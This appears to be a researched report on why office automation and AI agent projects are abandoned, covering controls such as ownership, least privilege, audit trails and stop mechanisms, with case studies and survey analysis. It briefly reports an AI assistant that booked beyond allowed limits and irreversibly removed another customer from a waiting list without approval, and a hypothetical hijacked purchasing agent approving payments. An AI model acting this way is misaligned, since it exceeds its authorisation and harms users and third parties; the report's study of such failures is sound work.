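# What abandoned automation projects reveal about controlling deployed AI agents

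## What counts as an abandoned automation project

Office automation transfers routine administrative work, such as paying suppliers, running payroll or answering customers, from people to software. Organisations have bought such software for decades and have abandoned much of it, in one case after spending more than a billion dollars. Auditors, inquiries, companies and participants have written post-mortems, accounts of why a project or system failed, for some of these failures. Companies now give the same kinds of work to AI agents, programs that choose their own steps. The post-mortems can help people who deploy agents if the projects failed because nobody was in charge, the software had too much access, or there was no workable way to stop it, since those problems would recur with agents. The post-mortems help less if the projects ended because the software cost too much or worked badly.

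Three kinds of system appear in these accounts, and a single task, paying a supplier's invoice, is enough to tell them apart.

### One invoice, three systems

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is software that runs an organisation's finance, payroll, purchasing and stock from shared data. Suppose a supplier bills a company for forty desks. A clerk types the invoice into the ERP system, which compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record. If all three agree, a manager approves the invoice and the system adds it to the next payment run. If the delivery record shows thirty-eight desks, the system holds the invoice and a person investigates the difference. The people who configured the system set the comparison and the order of the steps in advance, and staff make any judgements the rules leave open.

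A robotic process automation (RPA) bot is a program that follows fixed rules to copy what an office worker does on screen. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), an audit of the bots at the US General Services Administration, lists typical actions: copying data, filling in forms, signing into applications and sending emails. In the desk example, the bot signs in to the ERP system in place of the clerk, types the supplier number and amount from the invoice into the form, and submits the form. A developer chose each step when writing the script. The company can add the bot without changing the ERP system, but if someone redesigns the form, the bot may stop or type the amount into the wrong box.

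An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through software tools. An agent told to "pay this month's valid invoices" might find that an invoice charges for forty desks when there are only thirty-eight. It could then search the mailbox for a credit note, write to the supplier, amend the order or pay a lower sum, without anyone having listed those options in advance. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) report on a global bank's trial of ten agent platforms in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*. They place bots and agents on one scale, according to how much of a task the system decides while running and how much its designers decided beforehand. The bank defines agentic AI as a system that plans and carries out its own sequence of actions, where those actions change the state of other systems. The requirement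 to change other systems separates an agent from a chat assistant, which could give a wrong answer about the desks but couldn't make a wrong payment.

Real products mix these types. In most of the company deployments that Ali and colleagues saw, designers had fixed the order of steps and a model carried out some of them. Established RPA platforms now offer ready-made blocks that call an agent to draft a reply or route a message, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) includes a case study of an invoice tracker in which software turns the scanned invoice into text, a language model picks out the fields, and later steps check and route the result. Those checks do not fully compare the extracted fields with the original invoice, so a plausible but wrong amount could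 pass through.

Labels are a poor guide to which type a company has. The research firm Gartner (2025) calls it "agent washing" when vendors rename chatbots and RPA products as agents, and *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, criticizes the term "agentic AI" for covering everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows. So news that a company has dropped its "AI agent" means little unless we know who or what was choosing the steps.

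### Cancellation, rollback, replacement and demotion

Abandonment means ending a project or a live system before it has done what the organisation bought it for. It takes three forms.

Cancellation ends a project before the system goes into full use. The US Air Force spent over $1 billion on an ERP system called ECSS between 2004 and 2012 without gaining any capability from it, according to the Senate release *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Releases Report on ECSS Program*.

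Rollback means withdrawing a live system, or returning the work to an earlier version or to manual methods. It can be partial. Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system* describes Birmingham City Council's decision to take its schools off an ERP system it had introduced in 2022.

Replacement means putting a different or rebuilt system in place of the failing one. Birmingham chose to reimplement the same vendor's software for its remaining operations. Brock (2026) reported in *Councillor slams ‘lack of respect’ over delay* that this work was running late in March 2026.

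Demotion does not count as abandonment, because the organisation keeps the system and only reduces what it may do without a person. Gartner (2026) sets out four levels of autonomy. An agent at the first level only reads data and reports to the user who asked. At the second, it drafts or recommends, and a person carries out the action. At the third, it acts after a person has approved each action. At the fourth, it acts by itself within set limits, while people review exceptions and logs. A company that has let an agent pay invoices unaided demotes it from the fourth level to the third if it then has a clerk approve every payment. Gartner's forecast of how many companies will "demote or decommission" agents combines both outcomes, so it includes companies that will keep their agents.

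Ordinary retirement is also different from abandonment. By December 2022, the General Services Administration had 24 decommissioned bots, which its auditors defined as bots the programme no longer needed or used. Some may have done everything the agency wanted, so the total is not a count of failures.

An incident that leaves the system running with the same powers belongs to none of these categories. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security and intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user beyond the period the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. The directorate did not report that anyone had withdrawn the assistant. The episode still exposed a control gap, meaning a missing or unworkable means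 of limiting, checking, explaining or stopping what a system does. A cancelled project may have had the same gap or none at all. Gartner's 2025 forecast of agent cancellations lists rising costs and unclear business value as reasons, alongside inadequate risk controls. Each case therefore needs separate answers to whether the organisation abandoned the system and whether it had control of it.

### The basic controls

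Most of the controls at issue are familiar from any finance department.

| Control | Meaning | In paying an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The named person who answers for a system's results and has authority to stop it | The head of the payments team, who can suspend a payment run |
| Credential | A password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system | The login that a clerk, bot or agent uses to open the ERP system |
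| Least privilege | Giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it | Permission to enter invoices, without permission to change a supplier's bank details |
| Segregation of duties | Dividing a task so that no one both makes and approves a payment | One person enters the invoice and another releases the money |
| Approval step | A point at which an action waits until a person accepts or rejects it | Payments wait in a queue for a manager |
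| Audit trail | A protected record of who or what did which action, when and with whose authority | A log of each entry, change and approval, which the payer cannot edit |
| Stop mechanism | A means of halting a system and preventing further actions | A switch that disables the agent's login and holds unsent payments |

A deployment is governable when its owner can limit it, see what it did, explain it, stop it, and undo or repair its effects. These controls depend on one another. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, illustrates this with a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments.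 The excessive access also makes the company's audit trail nearly useless, because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and nobody notices for some time.

### How far the older lessons carry over to agents

The six agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents. Both can be right, because agents resemble older automation much more closely for some controls than for others.

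Scripted bots and AI agents are most alike when they work through a person's login. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built one of each to fetch breast-imaging reports from a laboratory's web portal for 69 patients. Both programs signed in with the treating doctor's credentials, with her permission. The login limits what either program can do on the portal, however it chooses its steps, so an audit finding about a bot's excessive access applies to an agent almost unchanged. If anything, the finding understates the problem, because an agent might use any function the login allows, while a script uses only those its developer wrote into it.

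The concern about speed also applies to agents, with a qualification. The GSA auditors warned that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before the agency noticed, and Gartner makes a similar point about agents that act alone. But in the test by Schulz and colleagues, the agent was slower than the script, taking about 207 seconds per patient against 16. Even at that pace, an unattended agent would process some 400 patients in 24 hours. The danger common to bots and agents is that they can repeat an action many times with no one watching, and the speed of each action matters less.

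Unclear responsibility is another recurring problem. GSA policy required the managers of the bot programme to make sure that each system's security plan covered the bots using it, but the programme's security officials told the auditors that this was outside the programme's responsibilities, resources and authority. A company could have the same disagreement over an agent. Mistakes may be harder to trace with agents than with bots. An investigator can read a bot's script, but where several agents pass work to one another, the six agencies point out that it may be hard to establish which component or design choice produced a wrong payment.

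The comparison between bots and agents is weakest for the kinds of error they make. A bot repeats a fixed mistake until someone corrects the script, while an agent can take steps that nobody specified. The shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths made both scripted mistakes and mistakes of the model's own. According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026), the assistant's remarks about a mother seem to have come from replies that staff had scripted years before, which a customer could trigger by typing something like a birthdate. Woolworths deleted the script. It could not fix the assistant's wrong prices the same way, because a language model composes answers from learned patterns and does not automatically check current data. The gym booking went further than wrong answers, because the unplanned behaviour was an action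 against a third person.

If a bot handles an invoice correctly today, it will handle an identical one correctly tomorrow, provided the screens stay the same. An agent may respond differently to the same instruction, so one success is a less reliable sign that it will succeed again. Schulz and colleagues ran the script and the agent twice, a week apart, and the agent's results varied more. Over the two rounds, the script decided correctly which reports to collect 98.9% of the time and the agent 96.5%. Those figures are weak evidence of how accurate agents are now, because they come from one stable website, which favours a script, and from a small, inexpensive model that was already dated. The difference in consistency is more likely to last, though better models may narrow it.

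Older bots also could not exercise judgement, so companies left it to staff and nobody had to set that limit. *ProAgent* (2023), an early proposal for moving from RPA to agents, presented this inability as a weakness to overcome. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) argues that the old division of tasks into automatable and not automatable no longer holds, since agents can attempt work that bots could not, with varying success. Someone now has to decide which tasks agents should not do, and RPA post-mortems offer little guidance on this.

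How much this limits the comparison depends on how much freedom the deployment gives the model. In the invoice tracker described earlier, the model reads the document and fixed steps do the rest. The model can supply a wrong amount but cannot decide to amend the purchase order, so lessons from RPA apply to the tracker fairly well. They apply much less well to an agent that has a general instruction and a login to the finance system.

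ERP failures are even less like agent deployments, because they mostly concern a large change to an organisation. The Senate subcommittee blamed a culture that resisted changing its working methods, and noted that the Air Force admitted it had not understood what implementing the system required. In Birmingham, external auditors described senior officers' ownership of the project as "absent or ineffective" and found staff uncomfortable about passing on bad news, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*. Neither finding is about a program acting by itself. Such cases are good evidence on whether anyone owned the project, could delay its launch and heard about its problems, but poor evidence on how to restrict an agent's permissions or catch an action nobody foresaw.

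Differences in size also limit the comparison. A team may be able to switch off a small invoice agent in an afternoon and enter invoices by hand again, but a council cannot do without its finance system. This difference shrinks as agent projects grow. Gartner advised in 2025 that companies will often do best to rethink workflows around agents from the ground up. A company that follows this advice takes on the kind of organisational change that the Air Force failed at, with software that also chooses its own steps.

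## How often projects are abandoned and whether weak control was the cause

Few of the commonly quoted percentages for abandoned automation are counts of abandoned projects. The best-known figures for AI agents are forecasts, and the usual figure for RPA began as a consultancy's impression of its own clients. Researchers have also run surveys, but they counted different things, and their results show less about why projects were abandoned than the headlines suggest.

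### Forecasts and an old impression

In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner did not say how much each reason would contribute, so the forecast could come true even if no project were cancelled for inadequate risk controls. The announcement also cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the results it gives cover only investment and don't show how often projects are cancelled or why. In the poll, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, and the rest were waiting or unsure. Gartner based its forecast partly on the view that the models available then could not follow nuanced instructions over time, which quickly became outdated.

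In a second forecast, published in May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they had noticed only after an incident. The 2025 forecast is about projects and this one is about enterprises, so it does not update the earlier figure. A company with fifty agents would count towards the 40% after demoting just one. Gartner did not explain in either announcement how it reached its number, and neither deadline has passed.

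Analysts made similar predictions long before AI agents. In 2015, Gartner estimated that 60% of big-data projects would fail over the next two years, and a Gartner analyst later put the rate closer to 85%, according to INFORMS (2019), a professional society for analytics.

The usual claim about RPA is that 30% to 50% of first projects fail. It goes back to EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), which said the consultancy had "seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY gave no sample, period or definition of failure. It also explained that companies often call it in after a first attempt has gone wrong, so it would see more than its share of failures. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) later attributed the range to "an EY study" and dropped the words "as many as".

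### Pilots that never went live

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) gives survey figures for how often organisations using or testing AI abandon projects before real use. In the later of two surveys, 42% of companies were abandoning most of their AI projects before that point, up from 17% a year before. The average organisation dropped 46% of its trial projects, or proofs of concept.

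S&P Global surveyed 1,006 people in October and November 2024, and an earlier group of 1,001 in November and December 2023. The 42% figure is therefore about two years old, although Lazzaro (2025), in *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail*, gave it as the rate for "so far this year". It also covers AI projects of every kind, at a time when 58% of respondents were still looking for opportunities to use agents and assistants, according to a shorter summary by S&P Global (2025).

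Some of these cancellations were probably sensible. A proof of concept tests whether an idea works, so a company that tries ten ideas and keeps five may be managing its money well. S&P Global attributes the increase to pressure on companies to deliver generative AI quickly. Companies may also have tried more speculative ideas in 2024 than in 2023.

The researchers asked about obstacles to AI work in general, not why the abandoned projects had ended. Respondents most often chose doubts about accuracy and tight budgets (29% each), followed by resistance from staff (28%). The evidence on control is mixed. The share of organisations that named security risks as a challenge for generative AI fell by seven points in the same year that heavy abandonment more than doubled. If security worries had driven the increase, one would expect that share to have risen. However, a fifth of respondents said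 that a shortage of cyber-security skills had caused a project's cancellation or failure. Organisations with below-average failure rates were also more likely, by over ten percentage points, to consider compliance and risk when choosing projects. But they also considered data availability more often and weighed more factors overall, so they may just plan better.

### Agents that companies withdrew

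In January 2026, Sinch, which sells cloud communications services, surveyed organisations about AI agents that deal with customers. According to Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 74% of organisations that had deployed such agents had been forced to shut one down or roll it back. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an outside panel supplied 2,527 respondents in ten countries. All were directors or above at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and were responsible for AI communications strategy. Sinch screened out organisations that neither used nor planned to use AI in customer communications.

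Only 62% of the organisations surveyed had live agents. Sinch's wording indicates that the 74% applies to that group. If so, about 1,160 of the roughly 1,570 respondents with live agents reported a rollback, which is 46% of everyone surveyed. Yet Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) opens by saying that nearly three in four enterprises have withdrawn an agent, and the trade publication Customer Experience Dive also wrote of three-quarters of enterprises. Even 46% would be too high for large companies in general, because the survey left out those with no plans for such agents.

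The wording of Sinch's question limits what the answers can show about causes. Sinch asked whether an organisation had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent "due to a governance failure". Of the respondents, 31% said yes because of a leak of personal or other data, 22% because of hallucination (a model stating something false) or brand risk, 16% because of a lack of auditability, and 4% for some other governance reason, while 24% said no and 2% did not know. A company that had withdrawn an agent because it cost too much had no matching "yes" to choose. Customer Experience Dive reported as a Sinch finding that governance failures caused a clear majority of rollbacks, but the survey asked only about rollbacks due to governance failures.

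Those percentages are also shares of everyone who answered the question. Among the organisations that reported a rollback, about 42% blamed a data leak, 30% hallucination or brand risk, and 22% a lack of auditability. Sinch wrongly treats one of the original figures as a share of rollbacks when it writes that 16% of rollbacks cannot be fully diagnosed. Another version of the Sinch chapter gives slightly different shares, but the order of the causes is the same.

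The 74% figure is not an abandonment rate either, because the word "ever" covers both a firm that switched off a chatbot for an afternoon and one that closed its programme for good. Sinch also found that 91% of the enterprises with a rollback had considered or were considering a new communications provider, which suggests that many meant to continue. Other surveys are even further from measuring abandonment. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) covers incidents that affected a business or its customers.

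### Why firms with better controls might report more rollbacks

The most surprising result in the Sinch survey is that the rollback rate rises to 81% among organisations that call their guardrails fully mature. Two invented examples show how this could happen when controls work well or make no difference, so the result alone does not establish that controls are useless or harmful.

Suppose first that mature firms are better at noticing faults. If 85% of them have an agent with a serious fault, and 95% of those detect it and withdraw the agent, their rollback rate is about 81%. If 95% of less mature firms have such an agent but only 75% of those detect the fault and withdraw the agent, their rate is about 71%. The mature firms report more rollbacks even though fewer of them have faulty agents. About 24% of the less mature firms still have an undetected faulty agent, compared with about 4%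 of the mature ones.

Now suppose that all firms are equally good at detection, but mature firms run more agents, and each agent has a 30% chance of a rollback, independently of the others. A firm with three agents has a 34% chance of avoiding any rollback (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so 66% of such firms report at least one. With five agents the figure is 83%. Firms with more agents are therefore more likely to say they have *ever* had a rollback, even though each agent is equally risky.

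Sinch prefers the explanation that firms with mature guardrails report more rollbacks because they detect more failures. In its survey, 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback against 69% of business leaders, which fits this explanation if people closer to a system see more of its failures. But that eight-point difference is as large as the difference between mature firms and the average, so the higher rate among mature firms could partly reflect who answered the survey. There is also some support for the explanation that mature firms have more rollbacks because they use agents more, since financial services organisations with more mature guardrails were further along in deployment. The rollback could also have come first, leading a firm to build stronger guardrails and then describe them as mature. To separate these explanations, Sinch would need the number of agents at each firm, the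 dates of rollbacks and guardrail improvements, and an outside check for faults that firms had missed.

Sinch's chief product officer has drawn two conclusions that do not fit together well. He told the press that higher rollback rates reflect better monitoring and control, but he argued in Sinch's own announcement that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less. The second conclusion does not follow, because governance can reduce faults and raise rollbacks at the same time, as it does in the detection example.

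Sinch recommends better communications infrastructure, which it sells, so Carey (2026), in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*, labels the study vendor research. Sinch says it did not direct the findings, and its commercial interest does not make them false. However, the statistical support for its recommendation is thin. Across 4,656 pairs of survey variables, the strongest correlation, 0.52, was between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. Sinch also reports that greater confidence was not associated with fewer failures, so this correlation does not show that better infrastructure would prevent rollbacks.

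### Rival explanations

A project with perfect controls can still waste money, which is the basis for arguing that projects are abandoned because of cost and value. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with experienced data scientists and engineers. In a newsletter, RAND said it had interviewed 65 people and listed the causes of failure. The first was that people misunderstand or miscommunicate what problem the AI should solve, and the second was missing data. The interviews are now dated because they were more about building machine-learning models than about agents at work. The respondents were also builders, who may see a manager's mistakes more clearly than their own.

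RAND's work is better known for a figure it cited, that more than 80% of AI projects fail, than for its own findings. The newsletter attributes the figure to "some estimates", and ITPro correctly described it as research that RAND had cited, but TechSpot reported it as the finding of a new report. RAND's 65 interviews can suggest why projects fail, but they cannot establish the failure rate.

US government auditors have tested the claimed value of automation more directly. The General Services Administration reported for 2020 that over 70 bots saved more than 240,000 working hours a year. That is about 3,400 hours per bot, or more than one and a half full-time jobs each. In November 2023, auditors found no evidence to support the claimed savings, and the results for nine of the ten bots they sampled differed from the programme's estimates. Officials at the Department of Housing and Urban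 Development claimed that 14 bots saved 13,644 hours a year, but the department's inspector general found seven bots and 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times.

Yet these audits are weak evidence that poor value leads to abandonment. GSA kept its programme, and the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) confirmed that it had taken appropriate action on the auditors' requests to measure the bots' performance and record what each one cost to develop. An agency that never measures its savings is unlikely to cancel a bot that saves nothing, so a bot of poor value can run for years until a budget crisis or an audit exposes the problem. The missing measurements also make it hard to separate problems of value from problems of control, because an owner needs records of what a system does to judge either.

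McDonald's most likely ended its test of automated drive-through ordering because the system performed poorly. The company and IBM began testing the system, which took spoken orders, in 2021. McDonald's ended the test in June 2024, citing "an opportunity to explore voice ordering solutions more broadly", as ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* reports. Customers had posted videos of the system repeatedly adding nuggets while they asked it to stop, and of orders it had picked up from other cars. Unnamed sources told CNBC that it struggled with accents and dialects. McDonald's declined to discuss accuracy, and IBM called the technology fast and accurate.

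*McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (Morris, 2024) reports that the drive-thru AI test covered over 100 restaurants and aimed to simplify work for the crew and speed up service. Accuracy therefore mattered economically too, because each misheard order that a crew member corrects uses up some of the labour the system was supposed to save. Closer supervision would have reduced the number of wrong orders, but it would not have made the system economically worthwhile.

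Later events support the reading that performance was the main obstacle. After cancelling the IBM test, McDonald's began testing a successor called ArchIQ, which runs on Google's technology. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* (2026) reports that ArchIQ had handled a million transactions at five test locations by June 2026. McDonald's plans to install it across its network, starting in the United States in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Better technology would not have brought McDonald's back so readily if the main obstacle had been something else. ArchIQ also weighs bags before they leave the window, which can catch a missing burger but presumably not an order that the system misheard and the crew packed as written. At Checkers & Rally's, voice AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, and the number needing help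 from the crew has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026).

Data leaks are the best argument that weak control was a cause. They were the most common reason for a rollback in the Sinch survey, and they have little to do with an agent's price or its skill at the task. An agent cannot reveal a customer record that it cannot open. A lack of auditability is also a control gap by definition. Weak control also underlies some complaints about performance. For example, an agent might read 1,000 invoices a month and get 20 of the amounts wrong. A clerk who checks each amount before payment can correct those errors. Without that check, the company has 20 wrong payments to recover, and its managers may decide that the agent is "too inaccurate" to keep.

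Control gaps are so common that finding one in a failed project does not prove it caused the failure. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. If four organisations in five lack one, many agents that remain in use must lack one too. An investigator would need to compare failed projects with similar ones that survived. S&P Global's finding about compliance and risk comes closer to such a comparison, but it concerns how organisations choose projects, not how they control live systems.

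Controls can also help to end a project by making it slow or expensive. One common mistake EY lists is putting small bots through documentation and approval stages meant for large software projects, which can stretch two to four weeks of work to six or eight. Senior managers then lose patience and withdraw support. Sinch reports that 84% of engineering teams for customer-facing agents spend at least half their time on safety controls. A company that drops an agent for this reason may record the cause as cost, though a critic could equally blame excessive controls or a platform that provided too few.

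A rollback may also be a sign that control is working. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive that high rollback rates were "almost" a positive, because some problems appear only when customers use a system, and firms that withdraw an agent want to get it right. His view seems at odds with his employer's forecast, which treats decommissioned agents as governance failures. Both can be right if the firm lacked a check that would have caught the problem before launch but could stop the agent afterwards. His argument is most convincing where the firm found the fault itself, stopped the agent quickly and later returned a repaired version, and much weaker where customers or journalists found the fault and the system stayed up.

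### Working out the cause from a post-mortem

Readers of a post-mortem should distinguish between what led someone to end the project, what let the system do harm, and the reason the organisation gave. New York City's MyCity chatbot is a good case to practise on because journalists, auditors and officials have all given accounts of it.

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In 2024 reporters found that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The city left it online, although Mayor Eric Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas" (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024). Officials added warnings and appeared to restrict the questions it would answer. In March 2025 they widened its scope from business rules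 to all city services.

The chatbot's errors persisted. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the chatbot refused to answer a question about disposing of business rubbish, then gave a detailed answer when auditors repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change a response. The technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that this figure left out some questions, and that including them would have lowered the rate for August 2025 to between 84.8% and 92.7%.

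The auditors and the office also disagreed about how to measure complaints. Of 70 users who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 gave it a thumbs down, which the auditors reported as 71% dissatisfied. The office preferred to divide complaints by all responses, which gave a rate of about 2% but treated every user who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure has a weakness too, because only about 3% of questions received a rating, and annoyed users may be the most likely to leave one.

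Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor of New York in January 2026 and faced a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that gave no reason except that its "beta test has ended". The search for savings triggered the decision, after a member of Mamdani's transition team saw press coverage of the chatbot and suggested it as a possible cut. Mamdani acknowledged that the sum was far too small to matter to the budget gap, so the chatbot's appeal as an example of waste probably counted for more than the saving.

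A different condition let the chatbot do harm. The city released it without catching serious errors, and nobody with the power to withdraw it did so for about 22 months after reporters published those errors. When auditors recommended structured testing for flaws, the technology office said it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

The next question is whether the project would have survived if the missing control had existed. The chatbot probably would not have. Thorough testing might have exposed the illegal advice before launch, but it would not have made the answers correct, and two years after launch the office still had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. A willing official could have ended it in 2024. Better control would have spared business owners a good deal of bad advice, probably by closing the chatbot earlier. Poor performance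 was the underlying reason for the abandonment, and weak control delayed it.

By contrast, weak control would be the cause if a company shut down an agent that handled invoices well but leaked one supplier's bank details to another because its login gave it too much access. Narrower access would have prevented the leak and left the company with a useful agent. Between these cases are projects that a control would have saved only by adding labor, such as a drive-through where a crew member checks every order.

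It also matters who wrote the account. Mamdani was blaming a predecessor for the city's finances, and the technology office was defending its own work. The Markup was reporting on the effects of its own investigation. McDonald's and IBM planned to keep working together on other projects, so both had reason to be polite about the one that had ended. These interests don't make an account false, but a statement that goes against its author's interest, such as Adams's admission of errors, deserves more weight than one that serves it. Similarly, a figure that both sides accept is safer to rely on than either side's percentage.

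Some failures are never written up. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, points out that even planning for failure makes people uncomfortable. Public bodies have auditors who publish their findings, while a private company can usually close a pilot without explaining why. A pilot that ends because it saved too little money gets no press coverage, so published cases probably overrepresent dramatic failures of control. But companies also have strong reasons to keep quiet about data leaks and unauthorised actions, which would have the opposite effect. The documented cases can therefore show how a missing control does damage, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of all abandoned projects involved one.

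## Naming who answers for the system

Appointing an owner comes before the other controls, because somebody has to decide what an agent may access, which of its actions need approval and when to switch it off. Two abandoned projects had nearly opposite problems with ownership. The US Air Force kept replacing the people in charge of its ERP system, while a cancer hospital in Texas let one determined leader work around the people who should have checked her decisions.

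### The Air Force's six programme managers

The Air Force wanted the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) to modernise its logistics. When it cancelled the project late in 2012, Senators Carl Levin and John McCain demanded an explanation, and in March 2013 the Air Force appointed a review team to provide one.

GovWin's *Air Force Reveals Causes Behind ECSS's $1B Failure* (2013) lists turnover as one of four causes the team identified. ECSS had six programme managers in eight years, an average of 16 months each, and above them five programme executive officers in six years, or about 14 months each. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted the same number of each in its own inquiry and concluded that the changes had left "no one accountable" for the failure.

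With terms that short, a manager who arrived in the third year would inherit contracts and estimates that others had agreed, spend months learning about them, and leave before anyone could test the results. Each manager could truthfully say that someone else had made the worst decisions. The review team attributed the turnover partly to the Air Force's use of temporary posts and the way it organises its purchasing.

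The governance structure for overseeing the managers also changed repeatedly, and the review team described it as confusing and sometimes ineffectual. Officials combined several of the Defense Department's methods for buying systems without clear guidance, which added delay and work. The team said this problem remained unresolved even after the cancellation. The Senate subcommittee recommended a single governance structure for buying ERP systems, to cut duplicate reporting.

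But missing ownership was one of several causes. The subcommittee's main finding was resistance to new working methods. An ERP system works best when an organisation first redesigns its procedures to fit the software, which is called business process reengineering, and the subcommittee's first recommendation was to assess the necessary changes earlier. The Air Force's reviewers added that the service had not grasped how much data its old systems held, so it could not tell bidders what it needed. It was also asking sceptical users to support a disruptive new system while still developing it.

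A manager who expected to still be in charge at delivery would have had a stronger reason to ask about the old data before signing contracts, and might have ended the project sooner. But keeping one manager for all eight years would probably not have saved ECSS, since that person could have misjudged the data just as badly. The project's problems may also have caused some of the turnover, because people leave projects that are going badly. Neither inquiry's published summary compares ECSS with similar projects that kept their managers, so the case supports at most the claim that short tenures contributed to the failure.

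The Air Force reviewers judged the outcome less harshly than the management. They said that much of the work "can be reused" and that ECSS "wasn't the failure people think it was", according to Federal Times' *Report Details Costly, Failed Air Force Logistics Project* (2013), although one top manager had called the resulting capability "negligible". Because the reviewers were judging their own service, their admissions about governance and turnover went against its interest and deserve more weight than their favorable claims about the outcome.

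### A leader whom nobody overruled

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had a clear leader for its project with IBM. Lynda Chin, who chaired the center's department of genomic medicine, conceived and ran the Oncology Expert Advisor. The project used Watson, IBM's machine-learning system, to read patient records and medical research and suggest treatments. Chin hoped it would help doctors elsewhere provide the same standard of care as MD Anderson's specialists.

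MD Anderson signed the first contract in June 2012 and extended it 12 times, according to CIO's *Texas hospital struggles to make IBM Watson cure cancer*. The project began with one type of leukaemia, added five more after eight months, and took on lung cancer two years later. By September 2016 the hospital had paid about $39 million to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultancy PwC, as Ars Technica reported, but no doctor was using the system to treat patients. IBM ended its support that month. MD Anderson called this a hold and invited new bids, but the outcome counts as a cancellation because the hospital had stopped the IBM project before clinical use.

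University auditors then reviewed six contracts for the work, worth $51.4 million in total, that the hospital had awarded without competition. Two lacked the required formal justification and approval, and someone had signed a change order without the authority to do so. Some fees were just below the amount that would have required approval from the university's Board of Regents. The auditors also found that the hospital had paid invoices whether or not the contractors had provided the services, and had spent donations before receiving them, which left the project $11.59 million short.

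The project also avoided the hospital's normal technology review. Chin maintained that the IT department's rules did not apply because the project was research, not IT. In Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she said that the chief information officer, the deputy and the chief technology officer had all taken part in weekly project meetings and should have spoken up if they objected. In her reply to the auditors, she treated their silence as agreement. The auditors conceded that the rules were ambiguous but concluded that the IT department should have overseen the work.

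Both accounts can be true. Senior IT staff could have attended every week without any of them having the job of approving or refusing the project. Objecting may also have been awkward, because a dispute that escalated to the top would have reached Chin's husband, Ronald DePinho, the hospital's president.

The missing review probably harmed the project. In 2016 MD Anderson changed its medical records software, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor to the new system. Its information went out of date, and staff told the auditors that they could not resume testing until someone had connected it to the new records. An IT department responsible for both systems would have had good reason to plan for the change. Chin, who had insisted on running the project her own way, had already left the hospital in April 2015.

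We can't conclude from the audit that bad management ended a good system. The auditors reviewed contracts, purchasing and compliance with rules, but not project management or software development. They said their findings were not to be taken as "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities" of the system, which an outside consultant was examining separately. Cancer specialists did tell them that the lung cancer version had been nearly 90% accurate in internal tests. IBM called the project a success that "likely could have been deployed" if the hospital had wanted it (McCallion, 2017, *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*). Chin also called it a technical success, but she and IBM were both defending their own work. A similar IBM project at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, did lead to a commercial product, though that doesn't prove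 its advice was good.

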